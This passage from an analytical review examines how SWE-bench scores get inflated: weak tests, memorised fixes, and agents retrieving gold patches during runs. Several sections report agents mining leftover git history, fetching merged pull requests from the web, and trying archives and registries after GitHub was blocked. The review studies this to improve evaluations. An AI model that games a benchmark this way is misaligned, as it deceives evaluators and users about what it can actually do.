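| Yu and colleagues | 584 from many systems, on 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | Generated tests, with two authors reviewing discrepancies | 92 (16%) |
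| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three systems, on Verified | All of each project's own tests | 68 (7.8%) |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | As above, plus generated tests and review of a sample | About 11% (estimate) |

The 7.8% is the hardest of these figures to dispute, because it relies on tests that already existed. Wang and colleagues ran the test files that SWE-bench's grader skips because the original pull request didn't change them. They discarded tests that check formatting, and reran any suspicious test 20 times on the gold patch to rule out random failures. In one Django task, a passing patch wrote session data in an old format that Django's own matching decoder could not read. An existing test would have caught this, but the grader skips the file it is in. Running every test lowered the three systems' scores by 4.5 points on average.

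Other wrong patches pass because the tests cover too few inputs. In the plotting library seaborn, a curve-fitting function was supposed to handle missing data. The original test leaves out both the x and y values of the same points. One system's patch dropped missing values from the two lists separately, which works as long as both lists lose the same number. When Yu and colleagues left out only some x values, the lists had different lengths and the function raised an error.

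Wang and colleagues describe a worse case from SymPy, which wrongly reported that a point had imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. One system's patch skipped the check in that mode. This removed the false error, but SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. A test that tries only the input from the bug report would pass with either this patch or a correct fix.

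Yu and colleagues also found a fault in how the grader reads test logs. Some tests print their results over two lines, and the grader recorded the second line as the test's name. For one Django task, its stored list of tests included "Regression for #9362", which is a description. These errors affected the stored lists for 271 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Correcting them exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes and that improving the tests would not have caught.

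Wrong patches that the project's own tests don't catch are much harder to count. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass under one of two patches and fail under the other. It found that 260 of the 877 passing patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the gold patch. Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so they examined 77 of the 260 closely. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't say what the code should do.

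One of the undecided patches is for matplotlib, another plotting library, which could not save certain figures. The patch drops the figure's canvas, the object it draws on, when saving and leaves it empty on loading. This is a common solution to this kind of problem. The gold patch keeps the canvas available after loading. The issue doesn't specify which behaviour is wanted.

The 11% estimate counts only patches like the 22 and those that the project's own tests had caught but PatchDiff had missed. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. An 11% share would inflate scores by 6.4 points (the paper's abstract gives 6.2), and a 31% share would inflate them by about 18. The true figure is probably closer to the lower one, since most of the undecided patches do something defensible, but the issue texts don't contain enough information to settle the question.

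Aleithan and colleagues' figures are higher but warrant caution. In their much-quoted result, GPT-4's score with the SWE-Agent scaffold fell from 12.47% to 3.97% after they excluded some patches. Over half of the excluded patches came from 82 tasks where the issue or its comments spelled out the solution. This is a defect in the benchmark, but the patches may be correct. On Verified, excluding only the 25 patches they attribute to weak tests lowers the score from 22.4% to 17.4%. Also excluding patches for tasks that spelled out the solution lowers it to 10.0%.

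The paper gives the corrected score as 3.97% in one place and 5.49% in another. The two figures appear to start from different totals. The 91 patches that the authors judged correct are 3.97% of 2,294 tasks, whereas subtracting the 160 suspicious patches from the 286 originally marked as resolved leaves 126, or 5.49%. One of the paper's examples of a wrong patch also looks doubtful. The authors object that a Django patch reverses only a dictionary's keys where the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary, but in Python reversing a dictionary yields its keys in reverse order, so the two patches as described should behave alike. Comparing patches by eye is difficult even for careful reviewers, which is a good reason to confirm a suspected fault by running a test.

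Yu and colleagues' corrections change scores by much less than Wang and colleagues' 6.4 points. They found 169 wrong passes on Verified across 45 leaderboard entries, fewer than four per entry, or about three quarters of a point. The effect is smaller partly because the generated tests exposed faults in only 26 tasks. The corrections still changed the positions of 11 of the 45 entries. Amazon's coding agent had led with 55%, and a system called devlo had 54.2%. Amazon lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%. A buyer could ignore a correction this small when judging whether a system is any good, but would need to account for it when comparing two systems with close scores.

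Adding tests can also cause more correct solutions to be rejected. A generated test usually treats the gold patch's behaviour as correct, so it can easily require some accidental detail of that patch. Wang and colleagues' 51 undecided patches show how often that could happen if nobody reviewed the discrepancies. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that tries to avoid this. The method identifies the code that the gold patch affects and generates tests for it, excluding behaviour peculiar to the gold patch. It then creates plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes further tests to reject them.

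### What maintainers would accept

A project can reject a patch even if it fixes the issue and breaks nothing. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest to review 296 patches that five models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR asked the maintainers to review the patches much as they would any pull request and didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one.

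METR also included 47 gold patches as a control. Their projects had merged all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 points below the automated grader's pass rate (about 35 points without it), and METR concludes that the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the passing patches.

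Only some of the passing patches that the maintainers rejected were false acceptances. The maintainers rejected some because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which the tests ought to have caught. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench's tests were never meant to measure. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review. METR says it isn't claiming a limit on what the models can do. The newest model it tested dates from 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones. METR also found that the grader's scores were rising about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate. It calls this weak evidence, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release.

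The study also contains some evidence against a high rate of false rejection. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 tasks, and found that it had rejected valid work on only one task. This can be consistent with OpenAI's 59.4% because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI took the tasks that were hardest for o3 and checked whether the tests would fail some correct patch. METR took patches that had actually failed, and a patch can be wrong even when the task's tests are unfair. A maintainer might also refuse a working patch for its style, and METR would then not count a false rejection.

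One in 27 is a loose estimate, compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. Still, it suggests that most failures on Verified by the models of 2024 and 2025 were real, and that correcting for false rejections would not have raised their scores much. The correction matters far more for later models, which fail so few of the fair tasks that the unfair ones make up a large part of their failures.

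## Testing whether a model saw the problems and fixes in training

A model that passes a task whose tests reject nearly all honest solutions may remember the fix. Researchers have tested for this by asking models to recite fixes, by asking them to name the faulty file without seeing any code, and by comparing their results on old and new tasks. They have found signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified with each method. Measuring how many points the memory adds to a score is much harder, and the few attempts suggest a smaller effect than the recall figures do.

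### How a fix gets into training data

Fixes probably enter training mainly through the projects' own code. Developers train models on recent copies of public code, and a bug fix usually stays in the code once the maintainers have merged it. The training data can therefore include a corrected function from a current copy of Django even if it contains no benchmark files. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the Verified fixes in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of training code with a cutoff of September 2023. They found all twelve projects and 78.9% of the gold patches. Companies rarely disclose their training code, but they are unlikely to have left these projects out.

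Release notes describe the same changes in words. Issues and pull requests reveal more because they pair the problem with its solution. How much of Verified has "leaked" depends on which of these you count. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2026) cites a search of the training data of StarCoder, an open model, that found duplicates of only 10.6% of Verified tasks. That search looked for copies of the benchmark's data, whereas Wu and colleagues looked for the corrected code.

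Problems and fixes can also enter training data from the benchmark itself. Anyone can download SWE-bench with its gold patches and repost it. Teams that submit to the leaderboard publish logs of their runs, so other models' passing patches are public too. Developers also train models on other models' output, which can include memorised fixes. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions and second-hand samples like these can remain after a developer has deleted every exact copy of a question. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which even masked or noisy versions of test examples raised performance almost as much as clean data of the same kind.

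### Keeping the text out

Benchmark authors can add a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, to their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on such a document. Authors can also put the files behind a password, which stops the crawlers that collect web pages for training. After its audit of Verified, OpenAI recommended passwords and strict filtering for canaries.

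Canaries and passwords protect only the benchmark's own files. SWE-bench's canary doesn't appear in Django's source code, in a blog post about a fix, or in a copy of the benchmark from which somebody removed it. These measures therefore suit benchmarks with newly written problems better than benchmarks built from public bug fixes.

For the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI chose projects under copyleft licences, hoping that companies would leave such code out of training. These licences require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination on Pro than on Verified, and no model recited a complete gold patch from Pro. The licences may partly explain this, but Pro's gold patches are also far longer than the fixes that OpenAI published as examples from Verified, which change only a few lines each. A model is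 much less likely to recite a long patch in full, even if it trained on the code.

### Asking the model to recite the fix

For each Verified task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to try different approaches, including writing the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

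Two of the three published examples are fixes to Django. One stops the login code from querying the database when there is no username. GPT-5.2 received the task's ID and part of the issue's title, then named the right class and method and produced the new condition exactly. The other fix stops Django from accepting usernames that end in a line break. Gemini received only the task's ID and returned details from the description and both corrected lines.

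The third example shows that Opus had clearly memorised part of astropy, an astronomy library, but it doesn't show that Opus had learned the fix. Opus quoted a comment and the code beneath it word for word from the old version of the file, and the gold patch deletes those lines. Any model attempting the task can read the old version, and Opus had already been told in the prompt that the fix stopped the conversion those lines perform.

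A small retest fits this reading. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, gave a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, nine Verified tasks five times each in separate sessions. On the astropy task, the model reasoned first and its patches varied. On the two Django tasks, it wrote the same patch all five times, in about five seconds and without any reasoning. Song takes identical answers as a sign of recall, but very short fixes would vary little anyway. The line-break issue, as Gemini recited it, includes the corrected expression, so a model that had never seen the task could copy it from there. Song also reports that a contamination score perfectly separated the remembered tasks from the others, but a threshold on that same score defines the two groups, so perfect separation was almost guaranteed.

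OpenAI's probes show that all three models had memorised some benchmark material. They don't show how common this was, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence. It also didn't run the same probes on tasks too new for any of the models to have seen, which would have shown how often a prober that knows the answer finds signs of memorisation where there was none.

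Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how often models show signs of having seen a task in training. Human experts revealed each issue to the model a piece at a time, from general to specific, and looked for correct details that they had not yet supplied. Every model tested showed clear evidence of exposure on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% is better evidence of exposure, because the 65% also includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well could often guess.

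Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, used a test in which the prober can't leak the answer. They gave eight models only the code just above each change, with no description of the bug, and asked them to continue it. The share of tasks on which a model reproduced at least one changed block exactly ranged from 11.7% (OpenAI's o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus). Some of these blocks may be short enough to guess, and Liang and colleagues didn't repeat this test on newer tasks to find out how many.

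Another test did include newer tasks. Models saw the issue and the file with each function that the fix had changed deleted, and had to rewrite those functions. The overlap score was the share of five-token runs in the answer that also appeared in the corrected function, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Claude 4 Opus scored 34.9% on Verified but 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. Familiarity with a project's style should help with both, so the drop suggests that the model remembered particular older code.

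However, most of a function is not part of the fix, so Liang and colleagues also checked whether each answer was closer to the corrected version or the buggy one. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the corrected version by a few percentage points, and the OpenAI models' answers generally by less than two. On the newer issues, most models' answers were closer to the buggy version. This is good evidence that some models had learned fixes as well as the projects they belong to. The difference is small, but its size is hard to interpret because a fix often changes only a line or two of a function.

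None of these recital tests shows a model using its memory to pass a task. GPT-5.2's reasoning about the Django parameter `edit_only` comes closest to showing this. The model recalled the parameter, considered that the code might predate the parameter, and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, so a search of the training data for gold patches would have missed it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model's reasoning was similar on the other 30 near-impossible tasks it solved.

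### Finding the faulty file without seeing the code

A model given only an issue and the project's name should have difficulty identifying which file needs changing. Liang and colleagues gave ten models this task and counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch. On Verified, the models were right 60% to 76% of the time.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with 76% on Verified. It scored 69% on a sample from the rest of SWE-bench, 59% on 217 mostly newer issues from the same twelve projects, and 55% on issues from other popular projects such as NumPy and PyTorch. According to the paper's chart, all ten models did 14 to 22 points worse on the newer issues than on Verified. (The paper's text gives higher figures for the newer issues than the chart does, which would make the gap smaller.)

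The wording of the issues does not explain the models' higher scores on Verified. Many issues mention the faulty file, but when Liang and colleagues excluded those, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 50% on the newer issues. OpenAI had screened Verified for clear descriptions, but most models did nearly as well on the unscreened tasks from SWE-bench. The paper's chart gives little support for its further claim that the models have a special advantage on the twelve projects, because several models did no better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other projects. The models seem to have an advantage on the older issues instead, as one would expect if material about them had been in the training data.

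The newer issues may also be harder to locate, though. A mature project has already fixed many of its obvious bugs, and its maintainers may have moved or created files since the model's training. A model could miss the right file path because its knowledge of the project is out of date.

Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar test on two Claude models. They compared Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection covering other popular projects, and with two batches from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new GitHub issues. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

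| What the model received | What counted as success | Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | Named every edited file | 65% | 12.2% | 17.4% | 12% |
| Issue only | Named at least one | 72.8% | 43% | 34.9% | 34% |
| Issue and list of files | Named every edited file | 76% | 21% | 43.1% | 28% |
| Issue and list of files | Named at least one | 83.6% | 68.6% | 87.2% | 74% |

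Prathifkumar and colleagues write in their summary that the models were six times better at finding edited files on Verified, which rounds up the ratio in the first row. That ratio depends heavily on requiring every file. If one correct file is enough, the model did about 1.7 times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox. The first two rows would be identical if each fix had changed a single file. They nearly are on Verified, but they differ by 31 points on BeetleBox, so many BeetleBox fixes must have changed several files. The researchers don't report the number of files per fix.

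In the last row, where the model had a list of the project's files, it found at least one of the right files slightly more often on the January SWE-rebench tasks than on Verified, although the paper says results on Verified were always significantly better. This suggests that the model struggled on the January tasks without the list probably mainly because it didn't know how the projects arrange their files. A model can know how Django arranges its files because the project is famous, without having seen any particular fix. The model still did better on Verified than on BeetleBox and the September batch, but the September batch has only 50 tasks, so its figures could easily be off by ten points.

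### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

A model can't have memorised a fix written after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Evaluators can therefore check whether its score drops on tasks dated after the cutoff. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-competition problems, records each problem's release date for this purpose. *Beyond the Black Box* cites a study that found a "cliff like decline" in GPT-4's results on medium and hard competition problems published after its cutoff.

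Splitting Verified by date no longer works, because most of its fixes predate 2023 and nearly all leading models have training cutoffs in 2024 or later. Evaluators need new tasks, which may be harder. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of Verified but only 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the model's release. Attributing the whole gap to memory assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, which nobody has shown.

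Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing models with different training cutoffs on the same dated tasks. Every model's score should fall at about the same date if the later tasks are harder, but at that model's own cutoff if the drop is due to memorisation. Evaluators need to know the cutoffs to make this comparison, and some companies don't publish them. Wu and colleagues had to assume that an undisclosed cutoff fell three months before the model's release. A clean set of tasks also doesn't stay clean for long, because the next generation of models can train on it.

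### How many points memory is worth

Suppose a model remembers the fixes for a share m of a benchmark's tasks. It passes a share p of those tasks with the help of memory, and would have passed a share q without it. Memory then adds

m × (p − q)

to its score. As a hypothetical example, take a model that remembers 30% of the fixes and passes 95% of those tasks. If it would have passed 85% of them anyway, memory adds 3 points. If it would have passed only 35%, memory adds 18.

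Recital tests give a rough idea of m but no information about q. They may also detect memorisation mostly where it matters least, because short fixes are the easiest to recite and often the easiest to work out. On a task like the `edit_only` one, q is close to zero, so remembering the parameter adds almost one full task to the expected score.

A model can fail a task even if it saw the fix in training. Wu and colleagues found 30 Verified tasks that all of the top ten leaderboard entries failed, even though the fixes had probably been in the models' training data. In 16 of the 30, the entries failed because they looked for the bug in the wrong part of the code.

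Two papers from 2026 try to measure how having seen the problems and fixes in training affects scores. Wu and colleagues removed the tasks that a model had probably seen and recalculated its score. They first tested whether each project was in the model's training data by checking if the model could complete rare words that recur in the project's code. Every closed model appeared to have seen all twelve projects. They then excluded each task whose fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. On StarCoder2, whose training data is public, the method caught 97.9% of the contaminated Verified tasks and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones.

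For most of the top ten entries, 174 of the 500 tasks remained. All ten scored lower on the remaining tasks, by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original scores, or about 4 to 8 percentage points. The leading entry, which used the model Doubao-Seed, fell from 78.8% to 74.7%.

Some of that fall comes from a harder mix of tasks. Tasks that people estimated would take an engineer one to four hours make up 8.4% of the full Verified set but 14.4% of the remaining one. Reweighting each entry's results to match the original mix shrinks the falls to between about 1 and 5 points, and Doubao-Seed's to 1.2. With so few tasks left, chance alone could move one entry's score by several points. All ten entries fell, but they were tested on largely the same tasks, so this is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

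The paper's headline figure, a drop of more than 20% on medium-difficulty tasks, is even less certain. On Verified, it comes from the one-to-four-hour group, where at most 25 tasks remained. Doubao-Seed passed 19 of the original 42 tasks in that group and 9 of the remaining 25, so two or three more passes would have erased the difference in pass rate.

Wu and colleagues' method can also understate the effect of memory. A model may have seen the fix in an older copy of the project or read a discussion of it, so some of the 174 tasks may not be clean. The method therefore compares tasks with more exposure to tasks with less.

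Chen and colleagues kept the tasks but disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting the code near the bug without changing what it did. Three models lost 6.0 to 11.2 points on Verified. A fourth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but they tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of contamination.

Renaming lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own, compared with at most 2 points for rewording the issue and 1.2 to 2.8 for rewriting the code near the bug. If models were mainly reproducing stored patches, one might expect rewriting the code to lower scores more than it did. This is only weak evidence that familiarity with the project matters more than memory of the patch, because a model could adapt a remembered fix to the rewritten code.

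Renaming also removes information that any programmer would use. In an example from Chen and colleagues, QuerySet, Django's name for a set of database results, becomes LedgerSuite. Even an engineer who had never seen Django would find the original name more helpful. In one case, a model took 217 steps on the disguised project, compared with 37 on the original, and still submitted the same patch.

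Chen and colleagues applied the disguise to the 110 new SWE-rebench tasks to check whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% both with and without it. This supports their view that the losses on Verified come from familiarity, but they tested only one model, and it solved only 19 of the tasks. A loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks.

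Both estimates are uncertain, but they help with a disagreement about what Verified can still measure. OpenAI says higher scores on it no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. Wu and colleagues think it can still show genuine trends despite contamination. The recent six-point rise in the best score is about the size of the effect these methods find, so memorisation could account for much of it. Memorisation is a poor explanation for the longer trend, because on the tasks Wu and colleagues considered clean for each model, the best GPT-4 entry solved 12.9% and the best Doubao-Seed entry solved 74.7%.

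## Checking whether the answer can be found during the run

A model that never saw a fix in training may still be able to look it up during the run. Evaluators can test for this more directly than for memorisation, by rerunning the tasks with access to the answer blocked or by reading the trajectories.

### Why the answer is usually within reach

SWE-bench and its relatives take their tasks from bugs that somebody has already fixed, so the fix was public before any model started work.

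The nearest copy of the fix is often inside the container, because setting a project's files back to the base commit doesn't erase the commits that came later. Git, the program that records the history, reaches commits through named pointers such as branches and version tags, so a leftover branch or tag can lead to the fix. Deleting the pointers isn't enough, because Git keeps the commits until a separate clean-up removes them (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). For this reason, *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of a search index for coding agents, deleted the later commits themselves and then checked that none remained. The check stopped 12 runs before they began.

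The project's public page holds another copy of the answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent, run with default settings, that had to repair a security flaw in xz, a Go package. After reading the description, it began with four web requests, the last of which fetched the official patch. Eleven turns later it submitted a fix and cited the page it had copied from. Switching off an agent's web tools wouldn't reliably prevent this, because an agent that can run commands on a networked machine can fetch pages without them.

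Package registries, where projects publish their releases, hold later versions that include the fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 post from the code-editor company Cursor, Jain describes an agent that found the hidden tests and the gold patch on a mirror of SWE-bench. Another agent, working on a 2019 bug in the data-processing tool jq, tried to reproduce it with the copy of jq installed on its machine. The machine's image was built after the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution.

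### One defect, found again and again

Later history left in the container is a simple flaw with a well-understood repair, and people have been rediscovering it since 2024.

In March 2024, five months after SWE-bench appeared, Cognition took steps to stop its coding agent, Devin, from finding the answers during a run. Its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes keeping only the base commit and the commits that led up to it, and removing the link to the project's home on GitHub. Cognition also warned that an agent with internet access might find the pull request some other way. Its staff read Devin's successful runs to check that this hadn't happened, which was practical because Devin had solved only 79 of 570 tasks.

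SWE-bench itself kept the flaw for another year and a half. In September 2025 Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported it to the maintainers, who stripped later history from the images and, according to Jain, did more cleaning in early 2026. Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro, also in September 2025, with the same flaw. A user reported it before the end of that year, and Connor Adams of Poolside, a company that trains coding models, reported it again in 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* cites all three reports.

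Poolside had noticed the flaw when one of its models improved implausibly fast on Pro during training. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, found it in two related benchmarks, Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench. SWE-PolyBench's published images did not have the flaw, but anyone who rebuilt them with the supplied code would reintroduce it. The team also found a milder form in SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) traces this form to image-building code that removed later history from Python projects only. For other languages, the code removed the link to GitHub but left the history, so an agent could find the fix using a pull request number from the task description.

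The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, encountered the flaw in its own runs on SWE-Bench Pro. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS contributed a fix to Harbor, a program for running benchmarks, and warned that Harbor's official images might still be vulnerable. Poolside later sent Harbor another fix for the same benchmark.

The flaw probably kept returning because a popular benchmark exists in many copies, including the published images, the code that builds them, versions adapted for other programs, and copies that laboratories downloaded earlier. Fixing one copy doesn't fix the others. Cursor's SWE-bench images, for example, were older than the maintainers' fix. Even after maintainers clean a benchmark's history, readers still need to know which images a laboratory used for its score.

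### How the search widens

After the later history was removed, Poolside's agents kept looking for the fix by trying to find the project on GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site.

Many of these searches failed. In two of Poolside's examples, one agent failed to copy the Django project from GitHub, and another, working on astropy, failed to download a published release. The astropy example is also weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, because the agent described the release as much older than the code it was working on. If that was right, the release could not have contained the fix.

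Blocking a site can also block legitimate uses of it. Poolside's set-up and grading steps needed GitHub to install software, and programmers have good reasons to read the source code of the libraries they use. Adams and colleagues found the block effective for the SWE-bench family, but they argue that no benchmark design can fully prevent this kind of search while the agent has network access.

Gui tested what models do when the answer cannot be found. He gave them 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, with the network blocked and all later history deleted. Nearly every model still tried to recover the fix, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some searched the project's history, then Git's internal storage, then the rest of the disk. These attempts could not raise a score, but they suggest that many models will use a leak if one exists.

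Gui's definition of an attempt is broad, though. It includes listing installed packages and system libraries, which someone working on the Linux kernel might do for ordinary reasons. The models also had read-only access, so they couldn't edit the code or test a fix, which may have pushed them towards searching.

### How far scores fall when the routes close

Cursor had a model read 731 trajectories of Opus 4.8 Max (Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting) on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditing model saw each task and trajectory, but not the grade, and judged whether the agent had retrieved a known answer. It concluded that the agent had done so in 63% of the successful runs. The agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web in 57% of trajectories, and took the fix from later history in 9%. Jain doesn't report how often people agreed with the auditor, so the 63% may be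 off by several points. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), which used panels of models for a similar audit, reports 87.8% agreement with human reviewers.

Cursor then ran the benchmark again under stricter conditions. Before each run, it replaced the project's history with a single commit, and it restored the original only for grading. It also blocked network access except to an approved list of package registries.

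In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower experiment at Amazon Web Services. They kept the internet off throughout and compared the public SWE-Bench Pro containers with copies from which they had removed only the later history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* reports a similar comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual with eight models, none of which scored higher after the clean-up.

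| Study | Benchmark | What it closed off | Model | Before | After | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Pro | History and web | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Jain | Pro | History and web | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Jain | Pro | History and web | Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Pro | Later history | Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.9 |
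| Gupta and colleagues | Pro | Later history | GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.3 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Pro | Later history | Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.4 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | Multilingual | Later history | Opus 4.7 | not given | not given | 8.0 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | Multilingual | Later history | Kimi 2.6 | not given | not given | 5.0 |

Cursor has an interest in this result because it has its own benchmark built from private code. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest loss it reports on Pro. The Opus figures also fit what the audits of Pro's tests imply. A model that works out every fix itself can score at most about 76%, based on OpenAI's count of faulty tasks. Opus 4.8 Max scored well above that with the routes open and slightly below it with them closed.

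Even the 73.0% score may include some retrieved fixes, since Cursor's strict conditions leave package registries open and Poolside's agents looked there. But closing the web also cuts off documentation, so some of the 14-point drop may come from losing legitimate help.

The losses varied widely between models. In Gupta and colleagues' main comparison of 13 models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost between 3 and 7 points, and the other ten changed by about a point or less. The paper's summary gives 6.9 points as the most the leak adds to a score, but its separate table of Qwen models shows Qwen3-Coder Next losing 14.4. That model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 in the public containers but seven points behind it in the cleaned ones. Its developer had published a score of 44.3%, close to the cleaned figure, so anyone who got 57.75% for it had reason to doubt the result.

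Rankings can also change on SWE-bench Multilingual. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting, and Composer 2.5 is ninth under standard conditions but last under strict ones. Opus 4.8 lost 4 to 5 points at its three lower effort settings and 8 to 9 at the two highest. This may be partly because a model that works for longer has more opportunity to look for an answer.

Jain concludes that retrieval is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, but notes that GPT models don't show the same increase. But when Scale AI later ran Claude Opus 5 on the cleaned tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 with network access, only 32 of 642 runs (5%) contacted a code-hosting site, and 25 of those downloaded the task's own project. Opus 5 searched far less often than the older Opus 4.8. The task descriptions differed because Scale AI had corrected them, and the scaffolds may have differed too.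 Opus 5 also solves nearly all of these tasks without network access, so it probably got stuck less often, and Gui's results suggest that models mostly search when they are stuck.

### Why two studies disagree about Opus 4.6

Jain reports that Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro when both the history and the web were blocked. Gupta and colleagues report that it lost almost 7 points when only the history was blocked. These results seem inconsistent, because blocking both should lower the score at least as much as blocking the history alone.

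Missing history can't explain the gap, because Opus 4.8 Max took fixes from the later history in Cursor's open containers. Web access can't explain it either, because Cursor's Opus 4.6 had web access in the first run but not in the second, which should have made its score fall further. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since a difference of six points is about 44 tasks.

The most likely explanation is that the two scaffolds led the model to look at the history at different rates. Gupta and colleagues' prompt suggested exploring the project first and encouraged very long thinking. Jain doesn't give Cursor's prompts, but he notes that the size of the gap depends on them and that attempts to find the fix increased when Cursor told the model to work without stopping.

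Gupta and colleagues also measured the prompt's effect by adding a paragraph that required four Qwen models to read a file's history before editing it. Without the paragraph, Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.4% in the public containers, and the researchers attributed 2.6 points of that to leaked fixes. With the paragraph it scored 66.8%, of which they attributed 23.1 points to leaks. In the cleaned containers, it scored 49.7%. The paragraph raised the model's score by 15 points on the same tasks, so a six-point difference between scores from two companies' scaffolds is unsurprising.

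CAIS reports a third figure for Opus 4.6, 56.7%, from another scaffold. It doesn't say whether it ran this test before or after its repairs, so the figure can't settle the disagreement.

The amount a model gains from leaks can vary with the set-up. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing in one set-up and 7 points in another. An evaluator therefore can't correct a published score by subtracting a fixed amount for each model. The reliable method is to rerun the exact combination of model, scaffold and prompt behind the score, with access to the leaked answers blocked.

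### Retrieving a fix and needing it

Cursor's audit and its rerun seem to imply very different amounts of inflation. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell by about a sixth without retrieval, though one might expect it to fall by more than half if 63% of its successes were retrieved.

Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of the model's score of 87.1, or about 55 points, and the other 32 points came from tasks it passed without retrieval. When Cursor closed the routes, the score fell by only 14 points. If all of that loss came from the tasks with retrieved fixes, the model still passed about three quarters of them (41 of the 55 points), so it could solve many of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up.

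Scale AI made this comparison more directly during the SWE-Bench Pro V2 clean-up. It found that an unnamed frontier model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks (68%).

That 68% is probably a little low, because models don't pass the same tasks every time. If you rerun only the 351 passes, a few will fail even if nothing has changed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that when a parallel repair project, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Ordinary variation should produce roughly equal numbers in both directions, so it probably explains only about 15 of the 186.

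Gupta and colleagues' figures allow the same calculation for other models. The last column of the table below is the points lost divided by the points that came from retrieved fixes.

| Model | Source | Points from retrieved fixes | Points lost with the route closed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | Jain | 54.9 | 14.1 | 26% |
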